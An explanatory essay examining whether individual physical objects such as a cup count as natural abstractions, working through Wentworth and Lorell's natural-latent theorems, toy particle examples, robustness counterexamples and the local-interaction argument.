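# Are Physical Objects Natural Abstractions? The Arguments and the Evidence

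## What it means to call a physical object a natural abstraction

A natural abstraction is a short summary of some part of the world that many different learners would come to use. A learner is any system, living or artificial, that builds a model from observations. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the physical world is full of such summaries, including most everyday concepts. Physical objects seem to be clear examples, since any learner could seemingly find a cup or a stone. Some theorists agree, but others think that an object's edges depend on what a learner wants, how finely it observes and which senses it has.

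A learner keeping track of a cup on a table could group the scene's contents in endless ways. It could treat the cup as one thing and the table as another, or it could treat the cup's left half and the patch of table beneath it as one thing and everything else as a second. A full list of the particles and their positions gives no reason to prefer either grouping. But when someone lifts the cup, the left half rises with the right half and the patch of table stays where it was. A learner with the odd grouping now has to describe one "thing" in two places, and must also remember separately that half of it always moves with a piece of something else. The ordinary grouping leaves less to describe and remember. The dispute is over whether this is true for every learner or only for creatures that pick cups up.

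John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), proposed the hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he argued that people care about trees, cars and other people rather than quantum states, so anyone who wants a machine to respect human values must first translate between human concepts and the machine's. That translation would be far easier if many kinds of learner reached roughly the same concepts on their own.

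### Two claims about the cup

To call the cup a natural abstraction is to claim that a short summary of the cup contains nearly all the information about it that matters elsewhere, and that different learners would find the same summary.

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth illustrated the claim about summaries with the water bottle beside him. The bottle contains roughly a mole of particles, about 6 × 10²³, but three numbers give its position in the room and three more give its orientation. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that one also needs to know whether the lid is open. Wentworth agreed, and put the total number needed in the single or perhaps low double digits. The summary omits the motion of individual molecules, which a person across the room could not use to predict anything.

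In that claim, "elsewhere" means the far-away variables, the parts of the world about which the summary is supposed to be informative. Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of Wentworth's slides, describes everyday abstraction as a summary of whatever information in one chunk of the world is relevant far away, and adds that people can pick the chunks so that the summaries are short. A short summary of the cup therefore doesn't by itself show that every learner would pick the cup as a chunk, which is the point at issue.

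The claim about convergence therefore needs its own support. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) call the claim that many learners use similar abstractions the universality hypothesis. They treat any particular mathematical account of those abstractions as a further hypothesis, which could fail even if universality held. Their argument for expecting convergence starts from a mouse running away from a cat. The mouse gains nothing by tracking how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise soon swamps the effects of those movements. The cat's position and direction have lasting effects, which would matter to many animals with quite different aims. Learners with very different goals can therefore need the same few quantities.

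The argument allows learners to keep slightly different quantities, and the same review shows why this matters. Suppose one learner tracks how fast a gear turns, another tracks its temperature, and a third tracks a weighted sum of the two. Varying the weights gives a continuous range of summaries. As Chan, Lang and Jenner describe his view, Wentworth expects most learners to avoid these mixtures and settle on a roughly discrete set of summaries, with slight variation around each. A cup raises a similar problem because its boundary could include the film of water on its base or exclude its glaze. If the possible boundaries vary continuously and different learners settle on different ones, then "the cup" refers to a range of summaries rather than a single one.

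Wentworth also argues from how people learn words. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an essay for general readers, notes that a one-megabyte image consists of eight million bits, so there are 2 to the power 8,000,000 possible images. A learner that relied on labels alone would need about that many examples to learn an arbitrary rule for which images contain a dog. People need only one to five, so they must do nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before they hear the word. One reader replied that a child who learns "dog" already knows about animals, heads and legs, and so has only a few differences left to notice. But this doesn't explain how the child came to know about heads and legs. The argument is also limited to agreement among people, who have similar brains and lives, and Chan, Lang and Jenner rate similarity between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general.

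### This cup, cups in general, and red

The subject here is individual objects, such as a particular cup, rather than kinds, such as cups or dogs. The literature on natural abstractions often treats the two interchangeably, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives examples of knowledge about a kind and knowledge about an individual. Knowledge about a kind is spread over separate things: someone can learn from many different pencils that pencils usually have a graphite core, then apply this to many more. For an individual, such as a single gear turning in a gearbox, the knowledge is spread over its parts, so one can estimate the gear's rotation speed from any small patch of its metal. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay that collects examples for testing the theory, illustrates the same distinction with balls in general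 and a particular ball named Bluey.

Kinds of objects raise difficulties that individual objects don't. A single dog may have three legs, so the general properties of dogs can't be determined from any one dog, and *Natural Latents: The Concepts* has to use large random groups of a thousand or ten thousand dogs as its parts. A reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* doubted that "chair" is a natural abstraction. Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common physically except that one person can sit on them. Even if that reader is right, a particular wooden chair may still be a natural unit, because its pieces move together whether or not anybody has a word for it.

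A property such as red is different again, because it appears all over a bicycle frame and also on post boxes and tomatoes. A learner could always identify colours correctly without knowing where the bicycle stops and the wall behind it begins.

### Existence and convergence

Philosophers have long disagreed about which composite things exist. In the AXRP interview, Filan mentioned one of their stock cases, an object made up of random bits of Jupiter, Mars and somebody's hat. He and Wentworth agreed that it is a bad abstraction, but that doesn't settle the philosophical question. Someone could hold that the scattered object exists but expect no learner to track it, or hold that strictly speaking only particles exist but still expect every learner to summarise some of them as a cup.

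The closest debate in philosophy is about natural kinds, which are categories that follow real structure in the world instead of human convention. Chan, Lang and Jenner compare the universality hypothesis to the view that such kinds exist. One difference is that philosophers disagree about whether artefacts such as cups can be natural kinds, while the hypothesis allows artefacts to be natural abstractions. A car is probably as good a natural abstraction as a tree, because once cars are common, any learner that observes the world has reason to model them.

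### Mediation, redundancy and natural latents

The formal version of the thesis needs two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable in bits, and is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to find out the variable's value. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin flip and an accurate written record of it share one bit, while flips of two separate fair coins share none. In symbols, with H(X) for the entropy of X and H(X | Y) for the entropy that remains in X when Y is known:

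I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from a set of observed parts, X₁ to Xₙ, and a latent, Λ, which is a variable in a learner's model that the learner infers rather than observes. They then set two conditions.

Mediation is the condition that the parts are independent of one another once the latent is known:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

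If a coin is flipped three times and nobody knows its bias, each result gives some information about the others, because each is evidence about the bias. The bias mediates between the flips, meaning that once it is known, the results give no more information about one another.

A latent is redundant if it can be worked out from any one part alone, so that H(Λ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every part i. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a picture of a bicycle divided into small patches, where any patch that shows some of the painted frame is enough to give the bicycle's colour. Colour need not mediate, however, because the patches may also share the direction of the light, and knowing that the bicycle is red does not remove that connection. The coin's bias mediates but is not redundant, because one flip is far too little to reveal it. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* considers the alternatives and concludes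 that no latent over the three flips satisfies both conditions.

A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, where the parts are well-separated chunks of the gas. Measuring any one chunk reveals the temperature of all of them, so the temperature satisfies redundancy. Once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about the motions in another, so it also satisfies mediation. Mediation means that the temperature holds all the information the chunks share, and redundancy means that it holds only information they share.

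Outside textbook cases, the conditions hold only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits. For redundancy, the error is the entropy left in the latent once one part is known. For mediation, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the true distribution and one in which the parts are independent given the latent. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats the process with the same coin. If every bias was equally likely, knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, out of a possible one bit. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

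These conditions matter for convergence because two models can make identical predictions and have nothing in common inside, a problem Wentworth and Lorell take from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. They prove that if one learner's model contains a natural latent, any other learner's model must contain enough information to recover it. The proof assumes that both learners divide the world into the same parts and make the same predictions about them, and that the other model also accounts for whatever the parts share.

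The last proviso matters a lot for objects, because the definition takes a division into parts as given and tests whether a latent over those parts is natural. It does rule out the odd grouping of patches from the cup's left half with patches of the table. A learner that knows the cup's shape can work out the whole cup's position and orientation from a patch of the cup, but from a patch of the table it can work out only the height at which the cup is resting, and not even that once somebody picks the cup up. But the left half of the cup by itself passes the test, since every patch of it gives the position and orientation equally well. To find the whole cup, a learner has to keep adding patches as long as it can recover the same latent from each new one. The two conditions make that procedure possible, but they do not specify which patches to start from or how large a patch should be.

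The size of the parts matters because a part that is too small may carry too little information. Three single coin flips have no natural latent, but a thousand flips split into two batches of five hundred do have one, the coin's bias. Similarly, one molecule is not enough to measure a gas's temperature. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* answers that many different ways of dividing a system usually lead to about the same latent, as long as the chunks are big enough and far enough apart. This is convincing for a gas. In a scene with several objects, the chunks must also not straddle two objects, and a learner does not know in advance where the boundaries between objects are.

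### Three premises and three rivals

The case for calling a cup a natural abstraction rests on three facts about solid matter. First, each part of a cup carries information about the others. Second, the parts move together, which distinguishes the cup from the table even when a still picture might not. Third, the parts interact locally, so a hand, a tabletop or a ray of light meets the cup at its surface, and the interior affects the rest of the room mainly through that surface. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses the first two facts when it treats a wooden chair as a single object to the extent that its pieces keep their arrangement and share a position and orientation. Being an object is then a matter of degree and can change over time. When a gas in a cylinder cools until it freezes, shape and position, rather than temperature and pressure, summarize what its parts have in common. *Towards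 a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* sketches a model of nouns for rigid bodies, which would include "teacup".

The opposing view is that object boundaries depend on purpose, scale and sensors. Furniture movers may treat a table and the crate strapped to it as one object, while a potter mending a cup may treat its handle as a separate object. Scale matters because, as *Natural Latents: The Concepts* acknowledges, a summary of a chair that is good enough for carrying it is not good enough for predicting how it will sound when struck. *A Test Suite for Concepts* lists differences in sensory apparatus, experience and quality of reasoning among the reasons two minds in the same environment might form different concepts. One commenter there added that dogs seem to sort things more by size and texture, while people sort by shape, and wondered whether useful concepts depend on goals. The reply was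 that different agents will form different concepts for all of these reasons, but that there is still hope that some concepts are so useful that nearly every agent will learn them. It described this as an empirical claim that someone will eventually work out how to test.

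## The argument from shared shape and shared motion

A cup's parts keep their arrangement and travel together. Wentworth and Lorell argue from these two facts that different learners would summarise the cup in the same way. Two theorems give conditions under which one learner's latent must be recoverable from another learner's model. In their model of a moving teacup, shape and motion are supposed to meet these conditions. The theorems are proved, but the teacup model is a sketch, and most of the argument's difficulties are in that model.

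### Two theorems about translation

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. For example, X₁ could be the left half of a cup and X₂ the right half. Bob's latent, Λ, mediates between the halves, meaning it accounts for everything they have in common. Alice's latent, Λ′, is redundant, meaning she can work it out from either half alone. According to their first theorem, Λ then determines Λ′.

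To see why, suppose that Bob knows Λ but can't work out Λ′ from it. He could learn Λ′ by looking at the left half. But the right half always gives the same value for Λ′, so he would have learned something new about the right half by looking at the left. Mediation rules this out, because once Bob knows Λ, neither half gives him any more information about the other. So Λ must already determine Λ′.

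The approximate version works the same way. Let ε_med be the mediation error, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the bits of uncertainty about Λ′ that remain after seeing the left half and the right half. Then:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

Given Λ, the left half carries at most ε_med bits about the right half. The right half leaves at most ε₂ bits of Λ′ undetermined, so the left half carries at most ε_med + ε₂ bits about the right half and Λ′ together, and therefore no more than that about Λ′ alone. The left half leaves at most ε₁ bits of Λ′ undetermined, so the total uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂ bits.

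Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a biased coin flipped in two batches. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, meaning that they are independent once the bias is known. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits, which is the uncertainty about the first batch's majority that remains after seeing only the second batch. Wentworth and Lorell count this error once for each batch and conclude that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Tracking the two batches' errors separately halves this bound, because the first batch determines its own majority and so contributes no error.

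A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant latent, so by the theorem, any other mediator contains at least as much information as the natural latent, and any other redundant latent contains at most as much. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same two parts, each can work out the other's.

Their other theorem covers the case where Alice knows only that Bob's latent mediates. Bob could use X₁, a complete record of the left half, which mediates because someone who knows everything about the left half can learn nothing more about it from the right. For Alice's latent to be recoverable from whatever Bob uses, it must be recoverable from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be recoverable from either half alone, which is the redundancy condition. Natural latents are therefore the only latents Alice can be sure of finding in Bob's model, unless she knows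 more about him.

The guarantee covers only the information in Bob's model. If Bob memorised every particle in the left half, he would satisfy it, and Alice could calculate the cup's position from his records, but he might have no separate variable for that position and never use it. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect learners to favour natural latents. Limited capacity favours keeping the smallest mediator, and having to cope with the loss of any one input favours relying on redundant information. How strongly these pressures act on real learners is an empirical question.

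Most pairs of things have no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that two parts have one only if some quantity calculated from one part always equals some quantity calculated from the other, and the parts are otherwise independent. The halves of a rigid cup nearly meet these conditions. Calculating the cup's position and orientation from either half gives matching results, and the tiny vibrations in one half are more or less unrelated to those in the other.

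### The teacup model

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* starts with a simple computer simulation that records the position and orientation of every particle in a teacup at every moment. If the cup neither bends nor vibrates, most of this record is redundant, because all of it can be rebuilt from the path of one reference particle and a list of every other particle's position relative to it. The path gives the cup's trajectory, and the list gives its geometry. The essay argues that both are natural latents, but over different parts.

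For geometry, each part is the state of all the particles at one moment. The cup's shape stays the same, so it can be determined from any single moment, which satisfies redundancy. Mediation requires the moments to be far apart. The cup's position now is a good guide to its position a second later, so two nearby moments have more in common than shape. But if the cup moves unpredictably for long enough, its early position no longer helps predict its later one, and the two moments have only the shape in common. More generally, according to Wentworth and Lorell, if part of a random process's state stays fixed and the process runs long enough for the rest to lose all trace of where it started, the fixed part is approximately a natural latent between the early and late states.

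The assumption that the cup moves around is important. If a museum vase stands on the same shelf for decades, its location at one moment predicts its location at a distant one as reliably as its shape predicts its shape. The natural latent over those moments would then include both. This argument gives a learner that has only seen stationary things no reason to separate what a thing is like from where it is.

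For trajectory, each part is the whole history of one particle. If the cup is rigid, the path of one particle gives the path of the cup, so trajectory satisfies redundancy. It also satisfies mediation, because every particle's path can be calculated from the cup's trajectory, so one particle's path adds no information about another's. One particle is enough because the simulation gives each particle an orientation. Without orientations, a particle's path would show where the cup went but not how it turned, and a learner would need to follow at least three particles that don't lie on one line.

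The essay concedes that the argument about trajectory assumes the learner already knows the geometry. Someone who follows a particle in the handle can't locate the rim without knowing its position relative to that particle. The essay suggests either adjusting the definition or accepting that trajectory is natural only given geometry. This is a minor point for a learner that has seen the cup before, since it can take the geometry from earlier moments. The problem is more serious for a learner meeting the cup for the first time, because it needs a list of the cup's particles to work out the geometry. The simulation supplies that list from the start.

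### Ten particles

A small example quantifies the argument about trajectory. Ten particles sit in a row. At each of 20 steps, a particle moves left, moves right or stays where it is, with equal probability. Each choice has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

If the ten particles move independently, their paths consist of 200 separate moves, and a full record takes about 317 bits. If they move rigidly, the row makes only 20 moves, and the record takes about 32 bits. A learner that knows the row's geometry can get those 32 bits from any one particle and use them to rebuild all ten paths. The row's trajectory is therefore an exact natural latent over the ten particles.

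Real matter is less tidy. Suppose that at each step each particle has a probability of 0.01 of slipping, which means making one of the two wrong moves while the row makes the right one. Slips by different particles are independent, so the row's trajectory still mediates exactly. But a learner that watches one particle can no longer be certain what the row did. Its uncertainty at each step is:

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.005 ≈ 0.091 bits

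Over 20 steps this comes to about 1.8 bits, out of the 32 in the trajectory. Watching more particles lowers it quickly:

| Particles watched | Bits of the trajectory left unknown |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.0006 |

With two particles, the learner can usually detect a slip because the particles disagree, but it can't tell which one slipped. With three, it can usually go with the majority. Pooling particles also tightens the guarantee about other learners. When the two parts are single particles, the theorem guarantees only that another learner's exact mediator leaves at most 3.6 bits of the trajectory undetermined. Using two groups of five instead lowers that limit to about 0.001 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend such grouping in general, because their error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows.

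Pooling works here because the slips are independent. If the five particles at one end slip together because that end has cracked off, watching all five is no better than watching one. The row's trajectory also stops mediating between the particles, since those five share a slip that the rest of the row doesn't.

The example also leaves out the forces between neighbouring particles, which keep a real cup in shape by pulling displaced particles back. In the example, a particle that slips stays out of place. The ten particles together average two slips in 20 steps, so over thousands of steps the row would scatter. A learner could still infer the row's movements from a large enough group of particles, but the row would have lost its shape. Keeping a shape therefore depends on something stronger than a tendency to make the same moves.

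### Noise and exactness

A 1% chance of slipping has little effect on how much information the particles share, but it destroys the exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) illustrates this with a random bit and a copy that is replaced by a new random bit 1% of the time. The original and the copy still have 0.955 bits of mutual information, but no variable except a constant can be calculated with certainty from each bit alone, because every combination of values is now possible. Likewise, when the ten particles can slip, the paths of two particles still share about 28 bits, but neither path determines anything about the row with certainty. Any claim that real objects are natural latents must therefore be about approximate natural latents.

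*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how good the approximation can be for two measurements that follow a joint Gaussian (bell curve) distribution. In its example, two cameras watch one room, and a latent must explain all the agreement between their views. Even when the views are almost identical, the second view supplies about half a bit of information about that latent that the first lacks. A similar result holds when two people each see a long run of rolls of a loaded die. Adding the second person's rolls doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimated bias, which adds half a bit of information about the bias however many rolls the first person has seen. If a learner accepts a little of both kinds of error, the best balance in the Gaussian case still leaves each at about a fifth of a bit when the views are nearly identical.

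This differs from the table, where pooling makes the error almost vanish. The ten particles there have only three possible moves, so enough evidence settles which one the row made. A cup's position is continuous, so more evidence can always refine the estimate a little. If a learner records the position only to the nearest centimetre, enough evidence usually settles the value, and doubt remains only when the cup lies close to the dividing line between two values. An error of half a bit about the last decimal place of a cup's position does little to weaken the idea that two learners are tracking the same cup.

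The theorems cover latents that each part nearly determines, while an earlier version of the theory also allowed latents with some randomness of their own. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever an approximate natural latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too. They then reported a fatal flaw in it, so that proof is still missing. The example of the ten particles doesn't depend on it, because their trajectory already meets the stricter definition.

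### A cup and a spoon

The argument so far has involved only one object, and *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* points out that its definition of geometry goes wrong when there are two. Suppose a cup and a spoon move separately. The latent that connects distant moments, and that any one moment reveals, is the shapes of the cup and spoon together. Two learners could agree completely about this joint geometry without agreeing that it describes two things. The essay says the model needs adjusting but doesn't say how.

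Redundancy across particles can help with this. If we add a second row of ten particles to the example, moving rigidly and independently of the first, a latent that mediates among all 20 particles has to include both trajectories, which takes about 63 bits. But watching one particle in the first row gives no information about the second row, so at least 32 of those bits remain unknown. The 20 particles together therefore have no natural latent, though each row of ten has its own. Any other group that mixes particles from both rows has none either, for the same reason.

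A learner could find the two rows by comparing pairs of particles instead of trying every grouping. There are only 190 pairs, but 92,378 ways to split 20 particles into two groups of ten. Even with slips, two particles in the same row make the same move about 98% of the time, which is typically 19 or 20 matches over 20 steps. Two particles from different rows match about a third of the time, or typically six or seven times. The learner can therefore recover the rows by grouping particles that usually match, without knowing the rows' geometry.

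So the gap can be closed for bodies that move often, move independently and don't turn. When a cup spins, particles on opposite sides of it move in opposite directions, so a learner that compared their movements would place them in different objects. The learner would have to check instead whether the distance between two particles stays constant. This finds the groups and their geometry together, since distances within the cup stay fixed while distances from the cup to the spoon change. But no single moment shows which distances will stay fixed, so to satisfy redundancy, the parts would have to be short stretches of time in which things move.

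The test also works only when there is motion to compare. If a cup stands on a table all day, a learner gets no evidence from motion that the two are separate. Infants use common motion to work out which visible parts belong together, and they would have the same problem if they had no other cue. An alternative that could work for things at rest is to look for the boundary across which a short summary carries everything relevant.

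Partial independence is harder to handle. Suppose the spoon stands in the cup and moves with it for 15 of the 20 steps, but someone stirs with it for the other five. A learner observing a particle in the spoon could then infer about 24 of the 32 bits in the cup's trajectory, leaving about eight unknown. The learner could treat the cup and spoon as one object with a redundancy error of eight bits, or as two objects that often move together. The theorems give error bounds for either choice but no threshold for how large an error is acceptable. Someone who thinks object boundaries depend on purpose can say that purpose sets this threshold. A defender of natural abstraction would have to reply with an empirical claim that the mathematics can't establish, namely that in most scenes the errors are either very small or very large, so any reasonable threshold gives the same objects.

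Redundant information about an object can also extend beyond the object. A learner could recover a cup's trajectory from its shadow on the tabletop or from the memory card of a camera that filmed it, though neither is part of the cup. The requirement of fixed distances excludes both, since the cup moves relative to the camera and the shadow stretches and shrinks. Shared motion therefore picks out the cup only when combined with shared shape, even though the model introduces them as two separate latents.

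### Dividing the world into the same parts

Alice and Bob can describe each part of the world however they like without changing the natural latents, but they must divide the world into the same parts, because a different division can produce different latents. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* bases the shared division on space and time. In it, Wentworth says he is generally willing to assume that different learners converge on the same idea of which things are near which. This assumption is fairly modest for learners that move around in the same physical world, but less obvious for a learner that only ever receives images, which would first have to work out that its images come from a three-dimensional space.

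To follow a particle, a learner also has to know which bit of matter at one moment is the same bit at the next. The essay acknowledges that using particles is the modeller's choice, and suggests tracking what is present at each place instead. Physicists often make this change when they describe fluids. But it weakens the argument about trajectory, because a fixed place just above the table contains a bit of the cup for a moment and then only air. A learner can infer very little from that place's history about where the cup went next. The argument about geometry is less affected, because its parts are whole moments, and a moment contains the same cup whether the model lists particles or places.

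### When predictions differ

The theorems require two learners to make exactly the same predictions, and no two real learners do. The essay's one numerical test shows the problem. It runs the same clustering program twice, from different starting points, on a standard dataset with four measurements for each of about 150 iris flowers. The two runs sorted the flowers in similar ways. Knowing the label that one run gave a flower left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other run's label, out of about 1.57 bits. This is within the theory's limits of 0.37 and 0.44 bits for predicting each run's label from the other's. But the two runs also made slightly different predictions about new flowers, and the calculation of those limits ignored the difference because the authors had no way to include it. The agreement is encouraging, although the theorem didn't strictly apply. It also concerns kinds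 of flower, so it is little evidence about individual objects. In a discussion of the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their results still aren't robust to small differences in prediction, though they mention partial ways around the problem.

Learners can make nearly the same predictions without having nearly the same natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), written by the theory's own developers, gives an example. Someone sends a million random bits through a channel, and a million bits come out. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the equipment is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, or roughly one in a quadrillion.

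The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits. For Alice, the message itself is a natural latent between input and output, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the input and output share almost no information, so his natural latent is empty, with an equally small error. Their latents therefore differ by a million bits. Making the message longer and the probabilities smaller brings both latents arbitrarily close to exact while widening the gap between them. The divergence between two learners' predictions therefore cannot, on its own, give a general limit on how far their latents differ.

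In an everyday version, Alice and Bob see a cup and saucer that nobody has moved. Alice is nearly certain that they are glued together, so she describes their motion with one trajectory. Bob is nearly certain that they are loose, so he uses two. Neither has seen any evidence against the other's view.

The disagreement might not last long once someone moves the cup and saucer. Suppose they move like the rows of particles, without slips. Loose pieces make the same move by chance a third of the time, so each step on which the cup and saucer match triples the odds that they are glued. After 32 matching steps, even Bob, who started with odds of 2⁵⁰ to one against glue, would think glue slightly more likely than not. Alice would change her mind after a single step on which they moved differently. The counterexample therefore matters most when learners have strong opinions and little experience,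 and less when they have watched the same objects move.

Several people who replied to the essay doubted that this sensitivity was a fault. One observed that a single short paper can decide between two theories of how the brain works, and that researchers who read it would rightly reorganise their whole picture of the brain. Another suggested that a sensible learner would find the natural latents under each hypothesis and keep track of how likely each hypothesis is, rather than look for one latent over a mixture of incompatible hypotheses. In the saucer case, Alice and Bob would both have a one-object model and a two-object model, and would differ only in which they believed. This answer is convincing when learners have thought of the same possibilities, but it doesn't help if one of them has never considered that the saucer might be glued.

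The essay considers other repairs. One is to replace Kullback–Leibler divergence with another measure of the distance between predictions, since a divergence that looks small can separate very different beliefs. The authors are reluctant to do this because Kullback–Leibler divergence fits so well with the rest of information theory. Another is to assume a single true distribution that all learners are trying to approximate. The most developed repair constructs the latent by resampling, redrawing each part at random given the other parts. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but the resulting predictions are only about 100 bits apart once either learner knows the latent's value. The authors later added a general bound for latents of this type, which they call mediocre because it gets worse as the number of parts increases,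 although that matters less when a learner pools particles into a few large groups.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) proves that a latent that stays natural as the probabilities of the hypotheses in a mixture change is also natural under each hypothesis. The cup's trajectory could be a latent of this type, since the left half of the cup moves with the right half whether or not the saucer is glued on. Learners who disagree about the saucer can still agree about the cup, and they then disagree about how far the object extends.

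### What no single atom reveals

A different objection is that the important facts about an object may appear only in the combination of its parts. A single atom in a dog could just as well be in a cat or an elephant, so no atom reveals that it belongs to a dog. Information theorists call this synergy, meaning information that several variables carry jointly but not separately, whereas redundant information is present in each variable separately. In the simplest case, two fair coins are flipped, and either result alone gives no information about whether they match, but both together settle it.

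The reader who raised this objection added a harder case. In a precisely engineered microscopic machine, one arm might be in the same position whether the machine is gathering material or travelling. The machine's state seems like a good abstraction, but it may not be possible to determine that state from any small piece of the machine.

One reply is to use larger parts. A macroscopic piece of a dog, or even one strand of its DNA, is usually enough to identify the animal. Requiring every atom to be enough was accepted as too strict, and requiring only that the dog remain recognisable when one atom is missing was accepted as too lenient. The suggested compromise was that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms should be enough. The obvious way to formalise this fails, because one can construct codes in which any 2% of the pieces reveal a message and any smaller sample reveals nothing.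 The pieces in such codes have to hold enormous amounts of information, so limiting how much each piece can hold might rescue the idea, though nobody in the exchange had a proof.

Another reply appeals to hierarchies. Atoms form molecules, and larger structures are abstractions over the molecules. The dog then has to be redundant only over parts at the level just below it, not over its atoms. The person who raised the objection proposed this, but admitted that it didn't yet work exactly. A learner that builds such a hierarchy also has to choose where one level ends and the next begins, and two learners might differ here too.

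The synergy objection is mainly about kinds, such as "dog", and is much less of a problem for an individual rigid object. The path of one particle in a cup shows where the cup went, to within 1.8 bits in the example with slips, even though it doesn't show that the object is a cup. The cup's shape, however, is synergistic across particles, because one particle's location carries no information about how the rest are arranged. The teacup model avoids this problem by looking for shape across moments, each of which contains all the particles.

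A learner can't tell from a single particle's path which other particles belong with it. The path looks the same whether the particle is part of a cup, part of a cup glued to a saucer, or a loose grain that moves alone. The learner has to compare paths to find out, so the information about membership is synergistic, as it was with the two coins. Larger parts also help, as long as they don't straddle two objects, because a patch of the cup already contains many particles that stay at fixed distances from one another.

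## The argument from local interaction

A learner can't use shape and motion alone to separate a cup from the table it stands on all day. But if objects affect the rest of a scene mainly through their surfaces, the learner could find them even at rest by looking for boundaries that little information crosses.

### A flower in a simulated garden

Wentworth worked out the idea with a thought experiment. A computer simulates a garden down to its molecules, and a user draws a boundary around one flower at the start. A program must then keep track of that flower, for example by listing the particles inside it at any later time. The obvious rules fail. Tracking the original molecules fails because a living flower replaces most of them over time. Tracking the original region of space fails as soon as the flower moves. Searching for things that look like the original may return a neighbouring flower,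 and will miss the right flower after it wilts. Searching for a region denser than its surroundings fails if someone submerges the flower in water.

Wentworth sorts the simulation's variables into those inside the boundary, those far away, and noisy ones in between. The noise wipes out most of the detail about the inside over distance, so the far-away variables depend on the inside only through some summary. The boundary extends through time as well as space, so that it specifies what counts as the flower at each moment. The flower is whatever lies inside a boundary whose summary is locally shortest, meaning that any slight change to the boundary makes the summary longer.

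Such a boundary follows the flower because one that stayed in place while the flower moved to another bed would need a longer summary. With either boundary, the summary has to include the flower's outline and colour, which affect passing insects and air currents. The arrangement of the flower's cells hardly affects anything outside it, but stays much the same from day to day. With the stationary boundary, the cells are inside at first and far away later, so the summary has to include their arrangement because the early arrangement predicts the later one. If the flower has a million cells, and recording each cell's place among its neighbours takes two bits, this adds two million bits. A boundary that moves with the flower keeps both the early and later arrangements inside, so the summary can omit them.

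The learner doesn't need to know how an object's parts are arranged. Someone looking at a flower from a window can't see its veins but expects their layout to be the same tomorrow, and this expectation is enough to make the stationary boundary require a larger summary. The user's first boundary is still necessary because a petal also has a locally smallest summary.

The reasoning also applies to a cup that never moves. Cracks, brushstrokes and mineral grains continue across a boundary drawn through the middle of the cup, so each half gives information about the other. Almost no such features cross the boundary between the cup and the table.

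### Determinism, microwaves and contorted boundaries

Two things can share information only if someone is uncertain about them. For a mind that knew the state of every molecule in a deterministic world, every entropy would be zero and there would be nothing to summarize at any boundary. Wentworth lists several possible sources of the uncertainty, including quantum noise, unknown starting conditions and an observer's limited knowledge. He thinks the last is the obvious answer but isn't fully satisfied with it, because he thinks even a mind with perfect knowledge should be able to use the concept of a flower.

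His alternative is a causal summary, which must predict what would happen far away if somebody intervened, for instance by cutting the stem. He expects chaos to replace noise in this version, since the effects of moving one molecule soon become too tangled to follow, though he calls this answer hand-wavy. But in a chaotic system, moving one molecule does eventually change things far away, so a summary that had to predict those changes exactly would leave nothing out. The causal version therefore seems to need a learner that can't trace such effects, which makes the summary depend on the observer's limits again.

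Detail about an object's interior may also leak out. A flower gives off microwaves, and a physicist three metres away might use them to map its interior. Wentworth answers that the boundary divides variables rather than regions of space, so a model can count the microwaves as near the flower wherever they are. He adds that the far-away variables of interest are those inside other objects, so the microwaves matter only if they carry detail from one object into another before noise destroys it. This is reasonable for most gardens, but it defines each object partly by reference to the others. A learner would have to find them all together, and the argument doesn't show that only one set of objects would fit. Installing a scanner in the garden would also lengthen the flower's summary. The flower's boundary can still have a shorter summary than neighbouring boundaries if the scanner lengthens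 theirs by at least as much.

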